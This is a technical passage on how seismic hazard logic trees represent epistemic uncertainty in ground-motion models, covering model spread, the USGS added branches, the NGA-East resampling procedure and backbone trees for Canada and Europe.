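Some of the European spread also comes from weaknesses in individual models. Contrary to the usual finding, one model predicts stronger shaking from normal-faulting earthquakes than from reverse-faulting ones, in which compression pushes one side of the fault up over the other. Only 93 of its 1,088 recordings come from reverse-faulting earthquakes, and Douglas and colleagues advise against using this part of the model. Including that part in a logic tree would increase σμ without reflecting much uncertainty about the shaking.

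### The error behind a single curve

When a team fits an equation to recordings, the data determine the median only approximately. A different set of earthquakes from the same region would have given a somewhat different median. The regression provides confidence limits for the median, but developers rarely publish them, and a logic-tree branch normally contains only the median.

Douglas collected the available estimates of this statistical error. Its standard deviation, in natural-logarithm units, is around 0.1 where a model has plenty of data and approaches 0.3 for the most poorly constrained models at the edges of their magnitude and distance ranges. It also increases above magnitude 7, where there are few earthquakes to fit.

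Teams that use the same recordings share much of the statistical error, so the spread between their models leaves out much of what it would include if each team had its own recordings and the errors were independent. For a suite with a spread of 0.20, adding an independent statistical error of 0.1 raises the total only to 0.22, but adding 0.3 raises it to 0.36. Sharing recordings therefore matters most at the edges of the data, where the statistical error tends to be largest. For the NGA-West2 models, the statistical error is generally smaller than the differences between the models.

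Refitting a model to more data can change its median considerably, as two Italian models show. In 1987 Sabetta and Pugliese fitted an equation to 95 peak accelerations from 17 earthquakes. In 2009 Bindi and colleagues refitted the same form of equation to 235 peak accelerations from 27 earthquakes, so the changes came from the data. Douglas reports that the old median was less than 5 percent above the new one for a magnitude 4.5 earthquake at short distances, but more than 50 percent above it for magnitude 7 at around 100 km.

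An excess of 50 percent is 0.41 on the logarithmic scale. Douglas counts the 1987 model among those whose statistical error approaches 0.3 at the edges of their range, so a change of this size is unsurprising. A logic tree with only the 1987 median would not have allowed for it. The case is limited evidence about suites because it concerns one model in one country, the new fit may also be wrong for such a large and distant earthquake, and other models of the time may not have erred in the same way.

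### Models used in another region

Sampling error concerns the host region, where the recordings were made. Analysts often need a model for a different region, called the target region. The two may differ in the stress parameter, which governs how much high-frequency shaking an earthquake source radiates, and in anelastic attenuation, the loss of wave energy to the rock along the path to the site.

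Suppose earthquakes in the target region radiate 30 percent more high-frequency shaking than those in California. Every model built from Californian recordings will then be too low by about the same factor. This difference adds to the common error, C, and leaves the spread between the models unchanged. An analyst with five excellent models for California could still have no measure of how well they fit the target region.

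Such regional differences exist even between well-recorded countries. Douglas compared recordings from Italy, Turkey and Greece with a single model for all of Europe, using earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 6 at distances of 20 to 60 km. He chose this range because it has plentiful data and anelastic attenuation has little influence there. On average, shaking was weaker than the model predicted in Italy and stronger in Greece.

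The RESORCE comparison is another example. In all five of its models, shaking decays faster with distance than in Boore and Atkinson's 2008 model, which was based mainly on data from California and Taiwan. Between about 20 and 100 km, the European models predict much weaker shaking. All six experts had chosen Boore and Atkinson's model for the European tree, and it then did badly against European recordings. But it was one of five first-generation NGA models, and an earlier test had found that family applicable to Europe. The comparison therefore supports doubt about moving a model between regions, but it does not prove that all the American models fail in Europe.

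Analysts can include models from several host regions and hope that their range covers the target region. Delavaud and colleagues did this for much of northern Europe because they did not know whether its earthquakes would resemble those of the Mediterranean or the Scandinavian shield. When models come from different hosts, part of the transfer error differs from model to model, so some of it appears in the spread. But most of the regions with enough recordings to support good models are highly seismically active, and the differences among them may be a poor guide to how a quiet, stable region differs from them all.

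### Curves that converge

The spread of a suite's predictions changes with magnitude, distance and vibration period, and can sometimes almost disappear. Aldama Bustos (2022), in *Methods for assessing the epistemic uncertainty*, calls it pinching when the predictions of all or many models in a tree converge, or come excessively close, for a particular combination of the three.

Models with different slopes can agree at some distance only because their curves cross there. Suppose shaking is proportional to 1/R in one model and to 1/R^1.3 in another, where R is distance, and both predict the same shaking at 30 km. The models differ by about 40 percent at 10 km and at 100 km. At 30 km, σμ is zero, although nobody knows the shaking there exactly. If earthquakes at about 30 km cause most of the hazard at a site, the hazard curves will show almost no uncertainty in the median.

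Models should agree more closely where recordings are dense, as the RESORCE models do near magnitude 6, but it is a problem when they also converge where recordings are sparse. Boore and colleagues report that the spread among the NGA-West2 models shrinks as magnitude increases. They call this counterintuitive, because large earthquakes are rarer and the uncertainty should grow. Douglas's calculations for recordings made since 1981 show the expected pattern, with a standard error of the observed median of 0.10 to 0.15 at large magnitudes and 0.04 to 0.08 for small earthquakes at large distances.

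This finding appears to conflict with the comparison by Gregor and colleagues, who found the largest differences for the largest earthquakes. For magnitudes of 5 to 7 and distances of 10 to 100 km, the five medians are generally within a factor of 1.5 to 2 of each other. Above magnitude 8 the factor is about 2 to 3, but only at distances below 10 km or beyond 100 to 200 km. The highest and lowest of five values from a normal distribution are typically 2.3 standard deviations apart, so factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.17, 0.30 and 0.47 in natural log units.

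Both findings can be right because they concern different magnitudes and distances. The largest earthquakes in the database, in Alaska in 2002 and in Wenchuan, China, in 2008, both had a magnitude of 7.9. Above that magnitude, every team has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the equation the team chose. Recordings very close to large earthquakes are also rare, so different assumptions can lead to very different predictions there. At moderate distances and magnitudes up to nearly 8, the teams fitted their curves to many of the same few large earthquakes, which probably helps keep the curves similar. Gregor and colleagues found that, at 30 km, shaking grows with magnitude in a very similar way in all five models.

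The spread among published models can be too small where all the teams rely on the same few earthquakes, and much larger where they have none. In neither case does it directly measure what is unknown. Some of the models' convergence at large magnitudes may still be justified. According to Douglas, a study he published with Boore in 2017 suggests that predictions above magnitude 7 are less uncertain than one would expect from the limited data.

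### The European tree and the site studies

If a suite of published models leaves out part of the uncertainty, studies that examine a site in more depth should tend to report more uncertainty. Douglas tested this by applying Toro's formula in reverse to more studies than the two for Mühleberg. He used peak ground acceleration on rock at an annual frequency of 1 in 475, except for Thyspunt, where he used spectral acceleration at a period of 0.01 seconds, which is nearly the same.

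| Location | Type of study | Inferred σμ |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, Turkey | European model of 2013 | 0.13 |
| Mühleberg, Switzerland | European model of 2013 | 0.18 |
| Edinburgh, United Kingdom | European model of 2013 | 0.23 |
| Berlin, Germany | European model of 2013 | 0.34 |
| Mühleberg, Switzerland | Site study | 0.41 |
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Site study | 0.45 |
| Bruce, Canada | Site study | 0.49 |
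| Thyspunt, South Africa | Site study | 0.51 |

In the European model, uncertainty is sensibly lower for seismically active Istanbul than for Edinburgh and Berlin, where strong earthquakes are rare. But even the model's highest value is below every value from a site study. Douglas concludes that the uncertainty in regional trees such as the European one is too low, particularly for stable areas.

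Mühleberg is the fairest comparison because it is the only location with both types of study. The variances of independent sources of uncertainty add, so raising σμ from 0.18 to 0.41 would take another source with a standard deviation of about 0.37, which is larger than all the uncertainty already in the European tree. The illustrative five-model suite also had values of 0.18 and 0.41, but this is a coincidence and not evidence that ρ was 0.8 in Switzerland.

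These values are probably somewhat high, since Douglas assumes that ground motion causes all the spread in the hazard. If the Swiss site study included more uncertainty about the earthquake sources than the European model did, the ground-motion trees differed by less than the table implies. Some evidence for large values does not depend on this assumption. Toro examined the ground-motion trees of several American site studies and reported values similar to the 0.23 to 0.69 that Douglas had found by comparing published models directly.

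Douglas acknowledges that the site studies may instead have been too wide. Nobody has measured the correct σμ for Mühleberg. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* compares 30 studies and finds no clear rise or fall in the level of uncertainty with the date of the study. In their replies to reviewers, the researchers accept that no study has a "right" level, because the level depends on features of the project.

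One reviewer argued that analysts often understate uncertainty where data are few, partly because they tend to use simpler models there. This fits Liou and Abrahamson's view that simple models have less epistemic uncertainty and more aleatory variability. Part of the gap between two studies could therefore come from how each analyst divided uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory, so the Mühleberg comparison is weak evidence about which of the two values was correct.

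### A test with models from 1981

Comparing predictions with later recordings avoids treating another hazard study as the truth. Douglas did this for a hypothetical analyst working in 1981, three years before anyone proposed logic trees for seismic hazard. He assumed the analyst would have chosen three recent models, by Trifunac (1976), Campbell (1981) and Joyner and Boore (1981), and weighted them equally.

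He then sorted the peak accelerations in the NGA-West2 database from earthquakes between 1981 and 2011 into 100 groups, using ten ranges of magnitude from 3 to 8 and ten ranges of distance out to 300 km. For each group he calculated the median peak acceleration and its 5 and 95 percent confidence limits. He compared these three numbers with the lowest, average and highest predictions in the tree. In his ideal tree, the lowest prediction would match the lower limit and the highest would match the upper limit.

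The highest branch roughly met this standard. The lowest branch was somewhat too low, so the tree was slightly wider than necessary. On a two-dimensional map of the kind Scherbaum proposed, the observations lay among the models. Douglas concludes that this simple tree would have been appropriate for a hazard study in 1981, and that analysts may not need more sophisticated models or trees.

This is direct evidence against the claim that a few published models are always too close together. The evidence is stronger than the standard error alone might suggest, because the confidence limits reflect what was still unknown after 30 more years of recordings. An analyst in 1981 knew less, so a tree somewhat wider than those limits was reasonable. More importantly, the three models roughly spanned the medians from later earthquakes.

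Douglas names several limits to the test. The models took little or no account of site conditions, and he tested only peak acceleration. He pooled recordings from different regions, which assumes that shaking does not vary between them. The period from 1981 to 2011 may also be too short, since a few well-recorded earthquakes above magnitude 7 with unusual shaking could change the results for those magnitudes. Douglas thinks the most important limit is probably that nobody can run the test for a region with few recordings without assuming that it behaves like the regions with many.

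The test also covers only one suite of models, and a suite with a large potential common error will sometimes be nearly right by chance. With the illustrative values of σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.8, the common error would be smaller than 0.20 in nearly 40% of cases. The correlation could therefore be high despite this one success, although the change in the Italian model does not establish that it is.

The second piece of counter-evidence covers many more models. In 2010 Douglas compared the median peak accelerations predicted by dozens of published models with averages from a large database, within narrow ranges of magnitude and distance. The predicted medians spread more widely than the confidence limits on the observed averages. Where recordings are plentiful, a large collection of models can therefore overstate how uncertain the average shaking is.

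This result is compatible with the low values for the European tree. Dozens of models published over four decades include old ones with different data and cruder equations, so their individual errors are large and ρ may be well below 0.5. An analyst who selects a few recent models removes much of that scatter. If the selected models share their data and assumptions, most of the remaining error may be common to all of them. The spread among the few models in the logic tree can then be too small even though the spread across the whole literature is too large.

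The confidence limits in the 2010 comparison also apply only to averages of existing recordings. They do not include uncertainty about whether a region with few recordings will shake the same way, and such a region may have no averages to compare the models with.

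## Adding branches above and below published models

An analyst who thinks a suite of models is too narrow can keep the models and add branches around them. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has done this since 2008 in the national hazard model that American building codes rely on. For shallow earthquakes in the western states, the 2014 version used all five NGA-West2 models. The USGS team thought these models were too similar to represent the uncertainty, so it added one branch above and one below each of them, for a total of fifteen branches.

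### The 2014 formula

The upper branch multiplies a model's median by the following factor, and the lower branch divides by it:

exp[0.4 √(n/N)]

Douglas explains that the factor depends on how many earthquakes the model's developers had data for. The USGS team used nine bins, combining three magnitude ranges with three distance ranges. N is the number of earthquakes in a given bin, and n is the number in the bin for magnitude 7 and above at less than 10 km, which usually has the fewest. For that bin, N equals n and the factor is exp(0.4), or 1.49, which the team described as an uncertainty of 50 percent. A bin with four times as many earthquakes has a factor of exp(0.2), or 1.22.

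The OpenQuake program includes these branches. GEM Foundation's *Source code for openquake.hazardlib.gsim.nshmp_2014* lists average values of the exponent, taken from the USGS documentation, and applies them to all five models:

| Magnitude | Less than 10 km | 10 to 30 km | 30 km or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 7 and above | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

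Under the formula, an exponent of 0.22 means that a bin has about 3.3 times as many earthquakes as the bin with the fewest. Small earthquakes at less than 10 km have an exponent of 0.37, or only about 1.2 times as many. By this count, recordings very close to a small earthquake are nearly as rare as recordings very close to a large one.

The program adds the exponent to μ for the upper branch and subtracts it for the lower one. It uses the same exponent at every vibration period and does not change the aleatory scatter σ. The central branch, which is the original model, has a weight of 0.63, and the upper and lower branches have 0.185 each. If the five models have equal weight, each central branch has a weight of 0.126 in the whole tree and each added branch has 0.037.

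### How much width the branches add

In the emptiest bin, the upper branch is 1.49 times the original median and the lower branch is 0.67 times. These branches have little weight, so they add less to σμ than the exponent suggests. The standard deviation of the three branches is

√(0.185 × 0.40² + 0.185 × 0.40²) = 0.24

The same calculation for any other exponent gives 0.61 times its value. Every model has the same three shifts, so the variance they add is independent of the variance between the models. If the original models have a spread of 0.20, the total is

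√(0.20² + 0.24²) = 0.31

In Toro's approximation with k = 3, this raises the gap between mean and median shaking from 6 to 16 percent. In the fullest bins, where the exponent is 0.22, σμ rises only from 0.20 to 0.24, and the gap rises from 6 to 9 percent.

Adding branches shifted by ±0.40 to the tree with medians of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31 g widens its range to between 0.13 and 0.46 g. The mean annual rate of exceeding 0.5 g rises from 0.00122 to 0.00141, about 15 percent, and the rate of exceeding 1 g rises by more than half. The 16th and 84th percentile hazard curves do not change, because the branches beyond the 0.20 g and 0.31 g models have so little weight that these models still fall at the two percentiles. A tree with more models would show some change, but this example shows why a tree's width should not be judged by two percentiles alone.

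The added branches also limit pinching, the convergence of many models at one magnitude and distance. Where the five original medians coincide, σμ would be zero without the added branches, which keep it at or above 0.13 in the bins with the most data and 0.24 in those with the least.

The added branches help less with an error that all the models share. In the illustrative suite of five models described earlier, the spread was 0.18 but the likely error of the average was 0.41. Adding branches at ±0.40 would raise the spread to 0.30, which covers much more of the error than the models did alone, but the tree would still be too narrow. Its centre would not move either, because the upper and lower shifts are equal.

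Because of the bins, the exponent within 10 km falls from 0.37 to 0.25 as the magnitude passes 6, which lowers the upper branch by 11 percent. An earthquake just above magnitude 6 therefore gives weaker median shaking than one just below it, which is physically unrealistic. This matters little in a sum over many earthquakes, but it shows that the upper branch serves to widen the range of predictions and could not be used as a ground-motion model by itself.

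### What the 0.4 stands for

Douglas says the USGS documentation does not explain the square root, but thinks it probably comes from the standard error of a mean. If shaking varies from one earthquake to another with standard deviation s, the average of N earthquakes has a standard error of s/√N. Moving from a bin with n earthquakes to one with N then multiplies the error by √(n/N), as in the formula. Douglas considers this scaling reasonable and approves of counting earthquakes instead of recordings. His main criticism is that the 0.4, from which all the other values follow, seems arbitrary.

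The formula assigns 0.4 to the bin with the least data, however much it contains, whereas a standard error would depend on those data. As Douglas notes, a model based on a single earthquake above magnitude 7 gets the same addition there as one based on hundreds. New data do not necessarily reduce the other values either. According to USGS's *Documentation for the 2014 update of the United States national seismic hazard maps* (2014), the new ground-motion models used about twice as much data on strong shaking as those behind the 2008 maps. If the number of earthquakes in every bin doubled, n/N and every factor would stay the same.

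New data can even widen the tree when they should narrow it. Suppose the emptiest bin, for large earthquakes at close range, has 10 earthquakes and an exponent of 0.40, and another bin has 33 earthquakes and an exponent of 0.22. If ten more large earthquakes are recorded at close range, the first exponent stays at 0.40 and the second rises to 0.31. Douglas would tie the value for the emptiest bin to the number of earthquakes in it, so that the added uncertainty would shrink as data accumulate and analysts could use the method in other regions.

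It is also unclear what the 0.4 represents. The weights 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185 suit branches at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution, which lie at −1.645, 0 and +1.645 standard deviations. Three branches at those points have almost exactly the standard deviation of the full distribution, whereas branches with the same weights at −1, 0 and +1 standard deviations have only 61 percent of it.

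This question also came up for two subduction earthquake models in the 2023 national model. Both were published with standard deviations for the uncertainty in their medians, and the branches had been placed at plus and minus one standard deviation. The USGS proposed moving them to plus and minus 1.645 standard deviations. The expert panel agreed in *Panel Review of Ground Motion Characterization Model in 2023 NSHM* (Stewart, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2023), because the old positions did not correspond to commonly used percentiles.

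The same correction does not apply to the NGA-West2 branches. According to the panel, the value behind them does not represent a standard deviation of ground motion. If the 0.4 marks the 95th percentile, the branches are already correctly placed and the implied standard deviation is 0.24. If the team had meant 0.4 as a standard deviation, the branches should be at ±0.66, with medians 1.93 times and 0.52 times the original. The table compares these interpretations, starting from a spread of 0.20 between models and using k = 3.

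| Added branches | Added standard deviation | Total σμ | Mean above median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 6 |
| ±0.22, fullest bins | 0.13 | 0.24 | 9 |
| ±0.40, emptiest bin | 0.24 | 0.31 | 16 |
| ±0.66, if 0.4 were a standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.45 | 35 |

If each earthquake counts as one measurement with the scatter of 0.57 from Baker's example, a standard error of 0.4 corresponds to about two earthquakes, and one of 0.24 to between five and six. The true equivalents are lower, because the scatter between earthquakes is smaller than the total scatter. The USGS value of 0.4 is therefore generous for sampling error alone. It may be a sensible allowance for everything the models share, but nobody has derived it that way.

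### Statistical error as a minimum

Al Atik and Youngs (2014) replaced the assumed percentage with an estimate of the statistical uncertainty in the median of each of the five NGA-West2 models, which they proposed as the minimum that analysts should add. Like the USGS, they represented this uncertainty with three branches around each model, which approximate a normal distribution.

A straight-line fit of log shaking to the magnitudes of N earthquakes shows how this error varies. The variance of the fitted value at magnitude M is

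(s²/N) × [1 + ((M − M̄)/d)²]

Here s is the scatter between earthquakes, M̄ is their average magnitude and d is the standard deviation of their magnitudes. The first term is uncertainty about the level of the line, and the second is uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further M is from M̄. With 100 earthquakes, s = 0.4, M̄ = 5 and d = 0.8 (illustrative values), the standard error is 0.04 at magnitude 5 and 0.13 at magnitude 7.5. Real ground-motion models have many more coefficients, so the same calculation uses all their variances and the correlations between them.

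The resulting additions depend on magnitude, vibration period and style of faulting, but not on distance. The dependence on faulting style is unsurprising, since Chiou and Youngs, for example, had only eight normal-faulting earthquakes among their 300. Distance may matter less because one earthquake usually supplies recordings at many distances. The USGS factors depend on distance but not on period or faulting style.

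Al Atik and Youngs found that their additions were smaller than those in the US national model. Douglas gives a statistical error of around 0.1 for a model with plenty of data. Branches at the 5th and 95th percentiles would then lie at ±0.16, whereas the smallest USGS shift is ±0.22.

The difference arises partly because a regression error is conditional on the equation. It does not account for a wrong choice of equation or for a target region whose earthquakes radiate more high-frequency energy than the host region's. A team can fit an unsuitable curve to thousands of recordings and still obtain a very small standard error. The USGS started from an assumed 50 percent, which sampling theory does not limit.

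The calculation ties the addition to evidence, since more earthquakes reduce the standard error. It also covers much of the sampling error that teams share when they use the same recordings. An analyst still has to add something by judgement for errors in the shared assumptions, so the word "minimum" in the proposal is important. The logic tree for a site in Idaho, described below, uses these terms for that purpose.

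### Turning models into a distribution

Branches added around each model overlap with the other models. In the three-model tree, the upper branch of the 0.20 g model predicts 0.298 g, almost the same as the 0.31 g model. The tree is wide enough to be useful, but its branches are no more mutually exclusive than before.

The NGA-East project, which developed models for central and eastern North America, tried to solve both problems at once. Its team treated the published models, which it called seeds, as evidence about a continuous distribution of possible shaking. It then divided that distribution into cells and used one new model for each. Goulet, Al Atik and colleagues introduce the method in *The NGA-East Ground Motion Characterization (GMC) Model* with a single case, a magnitude 6 earthquake at 200 km. After evaluating the candidates, the team had 18 seed values for this case. It calculated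 their mean and standard deviation, drew many values from the resulting distribution, divided the range into intervals, and chose and weighted a representative value for each.

Dividing the distribution of μ into more, smaller intervals preserves more of its spread. Suppose the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 0.50, and an analyst divides it into three intervals at 0.50 above and below the mean. The average values in the three intervals are −0.76, 0 and +0.76, with weights of 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. The weighted standard deviation of these values is only 0.43, because averaging discards the variation within each interval.

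A usable model had to cover magnitudes from 4 to 8.2 and distances up to 1,500 km. The team's full procedure had five steps.

1. *Choosing seeds.* Ten groups developed new candidate models. The team also considered ten older models and rejected all of them, eight because newer work had superseded them and two because they were out of date, fitted poorly below magnitude 5 and covered too few periods. It then extended the selected models to distances of less than 10 km and as far as 1,500 km where their developers had not done so.
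2. *Building the distribution.* A ground-motion model became a long list of numbers, one value of μ for each combination of magnitude and distance. The team set a target for the variance of each number and took the correlations between them from the seeds. It then generated new lists and discarded any that broke its rules for physically plausible shaking.
3. *Mapping.* The team drew the seeds and the generated models as points on a two-dimensional map.
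4. *Dividing the map.* It drew an ellipse around the part of the map that it wanted to cover, set to include 95 percent of the distribution, and divided it into 17 cells. Each cell supplied one representative model.
5. *Weighting.* Each of the 17 models received a weight based mainly on how many generated models fell in its cell.

The correlations in the second step keep the generated models smooth. In symbols, the covariance of μ between scenarios i and j is

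σᵢ σⱼ rᵢⱼ

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the target standard deviations and rᵢⱼ is the correlation across the seeds. If a seed predicts unusually strong shaking at 50 km, it usually does so at 60 km as well, so r is close to 1 for those two distances. Without this term, a generated model could be far above average at 50 km and far below it at 60 km.

The variance target determines how wide the final tree will be. Goulet and colleagues call it the critical step. They say the uncertainty should be lowest where there are data and increase beyond them, and should be larger than in the western United States, where recordings of strong earthquakes are more plentiful. Requiring more uncertainty beyond the data guards against a tree that is narrow only because its models happen to converge where recordings are sparse. The target can also exceed the variance among the seeds, so the tree need not be narrow when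 developers agree.

### Reading a Sammon's map

The map in the third step is a Sammon's map, the kind that Scherbaum proposed for showing experts which models resemble one another. It starts from a distance D between each pair of models, such as the typical difference between their values of μ over all scenarios. A computer places one point for each model on a plane and moves the points until the distances d on the plane match the original distances as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is

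E = (1/ΣD) × Σ (D − d)²/D

where both sums run over all pairs of models. Dividing by D makes an error of a given size count for more between similar models than between very different ones, so the map preserves close neighbours best. The axes have no fixed meaning, because turning the whole map leaves every distance unchanged.

A model and its copies shifted up and down by the same amount lie on a straight line in the original space. This is true of the USGS branches, even though their shifts vary from bin to bin. Models that predict faster or slower decay with distance lie off that line. The NGA-East team filled an area of the map, so it could include combinations of level and shape that no published model had, such as strong shaking near the earthquake with rapid decay.

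Flattening can distort the differences between models. Four models that all differ from one another by the same amount cannot all be the same distance apart on a plane, so some points end up too close together or too far apart. Two models can therefore share a cell even though they differ in ways that matter at a particular site. The map also depends on which magnitudes and source-to-site distances the analyst includes. A model that differs from the others only beyond 500 km will not stand out on a map made from shorter distances.

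### What the procedure cost

Goulet and colleagues list more than 100 collaborators on NGA-East, which combined a research programme with a Level 3 study under the SSHAC guidelines, a process that requires extensive documentation and review. The project gives users tables of median shaking by magnitude and distance rather than equations. There are 17 medians for each vibration frequency, plus adjustments for earthquake depth and for the Gulf Coast.

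Goulet, Bozorgnia and colleagues (2021), in *NGA-East Ground-Motion Characterization model part I*, describe the process as repeatable and say it quantified epistemic uncertainty more objectively than before, with less reliance on expert opinion. It is repeatable, since another team could rerun the calculation with the same inputs. The weights are also more objective and rely less on expert opinion, because no expert had to decide how much to trust each developer's model. But people still chose the seeds, the variance target, the rules for plausible shaking, the scenarios on the map, the size of the ellipse and the number of cells. The procedure moved judgement away from named models and towards the range of shaking, which is what an engineer needs to know. An outsider can also inspect the variance target directly, whereas the width of an ordinary suite is an unplanned result of which models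 the analyst selected.

Recordings had little influence on the weights. For frequencies from 1 to 10 Hz, a cell's weight was based 80 percent on its share of the generated models and 10 percent on each of two measures of fit to the data. At all other frequencies, it was based only on the share of generated models. If a cell holds 8 percent of the generated models and both measures of fit would give it 16 percent, its final weight is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 16, or 9.6 percent, which is only a fifth more than its share of the models. This caution makes sense when the recordings come mostly from small or distant earthquakes, but it means the seeds largely determine where the distribution is centred.

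From later comparisons, Stewart and colleagues report that the centre of the NGA-East models, used with the site-amplification models of the 2018 national hazard model, predicts too much shaking at short periods and too little at long ones. The error could come from the seeds, in which case the resampling carried it into all 17 models, or from the amplification models, which convert shaking on very hard rock to shaking on softer ground. In *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model*, Petersen, Shumway and colleagues (2023) say it is still unclear how to divide the correction between the two.

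### The 2023 national model

The USGS has used more than one remedy. For shallow earthquakes in the western states, the 2023 model uses four of the five NGA-West2 models, leaving out the one by Idriss, and keeps the additional uncertainty from 2014. The panel had advised keeping it for the time being because improving it would take a large effort. The panel would have preferred that the USGS treat the Al Atik and Youngs values as a minimum, but could not tell whether it was doing so. Petersen and colleagues also use the four models with added uncertainty for shallow earthquakes in Alaska.

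For great earthquakes on the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific Northwest, the USGS widened the logic tree by keeping two older models, from 2006 and 2009. These share 25 percent of the weight, mainly to increase the uncertainty at periods above one second. Three new models share the other 75 percent, and each has its own upper and lower branches. The panel had suggested dropping the 2006 model, which is out of date and relies on Japanese data with different rates of decay.

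The panel also proposed a replacement for the 2009 model, which is based on computer simulations. More recent simulations of magnitude 9 earthquakes in Cascadia give long-period shaking about 0.2 higher in natural-log units, or 22 percent stronger, than one of the new models. An analyst could create the extra branch by raising that model by 0.2. The adjustment would have a stated size and a physical reason, whereas using an old model also brings in all its other differences from the new ones. If the USGS did not adopt this alternative, the panel thought it better to keep the 2009 model than to lose the uncertainty it added.

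In the central and eastern states, the tree has included 31 models since 2018, 17 from NGA-East and 14 updated seeds. The two groups overlap because the NGA-East team generated its 17 models from seeds. The 2023 version adds a correction for the bias at short and long periods, but only on some branches, because the correction is new and less tested. The USGS had proposed a weight of 0.5 for the corrected branches, and the panel thought a higher weight could be justified. With equal weights, a correction of 0.30 at a given period would move the centre of the tree by 0.15 and add 0.15 to the standard deviation. If the correction is right, half of the bias remains in the centre and appears as uncertainty.

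Moschetti and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 US National Seismic Hazard Model*, found that these adjustments to the centre of the eastern models changed the calculated hazard over wide areas.

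## One central model scaled for a country or a continent

A backbone logic tree usually starts from one central ground-motion model, the backbone, and the analyst makes the other branches by scaling or adjusting it. The USGS instead adds its branches around several published models. Weatherill and Cotton (2020), in *A ground motion logic tree for seismic hazard analysis*, trace the backbone approach to papers by Bommer in 2012, Atkinson and Adams in 2013, and Atkinson, Bommer and Abrahamson in 2014. The approach is not sharply distinct from older practice. Douglas accepts a handful of starting models as well as a single one, and he counts the added USGS branches as a simple form of the approach.

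The adjustments to the central model represent uncertainty about physical properties of the target region, mainly the stress parameter and anelastic attenuation. The analyst estimates how much stronger or weaker the shaking in this region could be than the central model predicts, instead of judging how far to trust each team's equation.

### Choosing the spread

Suppose an analyst has the three models with medians of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31 g. Their σμ is 0.18, but the analyst believes the real uncertainty is about 0.40. The analyst can keep the 0.25 g model as the backbone and add one branch above it and one below, each 1.645 × 0.40 = 0.66 away on the logarithmic scale. The three medians are then 0.13, 0.25 and 0.48 g. With weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185, their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.40. The mean annual rate of exceeding 0.5 g rises from 0.00122 to 0.00160.

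The weight of 0.185 on the top branch of this tree is the probability the analyst assigns to the median being near 0.48 g. If another team publishes a near copy of the 0.31 g model, the tree does not change, because the copy gives no reason to shift the centre or change the width. In *Calibrating the backbone approach* (2018), Douglas lists the visible level of uncertainty and the clearer meaning of the weights among the method's attractions, and adds that the branches are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive.

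For a single magnitude and distance, each branch of a scaled backbone model can represent an interval of shaking, and if the intervals cover every value, exactly one contains the true median. This interpretation is less accurate for a whole model, because multiplying the backbone by a constant doesn't change how shaking decays with distance or grows with magnitude. If shaking in the target region decays faster than the backbone predicts, no branch is right at every distance. Most backbone trees therefore include some branches that change the shape of the curve.

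The analyst must also find the value of 0.40, because the method does not supply it. *Calibrating the backbone approach* describes this as one of the principal challenges. Elsewhere, Douglas asks how anyone could know the uncertainty for a country where no instrument has recorded an earthquake above magnitude 5 from within 50 km. The trees built for Canada and Europe differ mainly in how their developers answered that question.

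### Three branches for Canada

Atkinson and Adams developed their models for the hazard calculations behind the Canadian building code. Douglas reports that, for shallow earthquakes in western Canada, they compared the first-generation NGA models with one another and with averages of recordings, at the magnitudes and distances that matter most for hazard there. They used Boore and Atkinson's 2008 model as the central model and defined an upper and a lower model to cover the range of the published medians.

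The upper and lower models differ from the central model by 0.23 to 0.69 natural-logarithm units, and the difference depends weakly on distance. The upper model therefore predicts 1.26 to 2 times the central shaking. According to Bauer, the 2015 national hazard maps used three alternative weighted equations from this work.

σμ depends on the branch weights as well as the offsets. Offsets of 0.23 to 0.69 would give a σμ of 0.14 to 0.42 if the outer branches had weights of 0.185 each, and 0.16 to 0.49 if the weights were 0.25 each.

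In western Canada, Atkinson and Adams based the width on the disagreement among published models, so it would omit any error common to all the NGA models unless the averages of recordings exposed that error. They departed from this method in eastern Canada, a stable continental region with fewer useful recordings. The published models for the east agreed more closely than the western ones at some magnitudes and distances, which, taken at face value, would have meant that seismologists knew more about shaking in the east than in the west.

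Atkinson and Adams treated the uncertainty in western Canada, the best-studied part of the country, as a lower limit for every other region. They therefore widened the eastern tree beyond the spread of the eastern models. If the eastern models suggested an offset of 0.20 where the western tree had 0.35, for example, the rule would require at least 0.35. An analyst using a suite of published models could not make this correction by reweighting similar models and would have to add others that differed more. The rule sets only a minimum, so analysts must still judge how far the eastern uncertainty should exceed it.

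Kolaj reports that Canada's later ground-motion models predict higher hazard in most places. Douglas argues that a good hazard study should include enough uncertainty for its percentile range to overlap broadly with that of a later study. The Canadian increase came from changes in median shaking, site amplification and aleatory variability, whereas the upper and lower branches of the 2013 trees allowed only for uncertainty in the median. The increase therefore does not show that the 2013 trees fell short of Douglas's standard.

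### A backbone that inherits its width

*Pan-European Representative GMPE Model* (Garcia-Fernandez, Gehl and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar three-branch design for Europe, based on four models developed from the RESORCE archive. The central branch is the geometric mean of the four models' predictions at each magnitude and distance. The upper and lower branches lie one standard deviation above and below it, calculated from the logarithms of the predictions. The result is a table of values, so it needs no equation of its own.

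To reduce pinching, they smoothed the standard deviation across neighbouring distances:

s′ₖ = 0.25 sₖ₋₁ + 0.50 sₖ + 0.25 sₖ₊₁

If the models differ by 0.20 at two distances and cross at the distance in between, smoothing raises the difference there from zero to 0.10. This corrects a narrow crossing but has little effect where the models agree over a wide range of distances for no good reason.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues average four published models with unequal weights, although they count it as an advantage that nobody has to assign weights. Two of the models have separate versions for normal and strike-slip faulting, and the team entered both versions. Those two models therefore contribute a third of the average each, and the other two contribute a sixth each.

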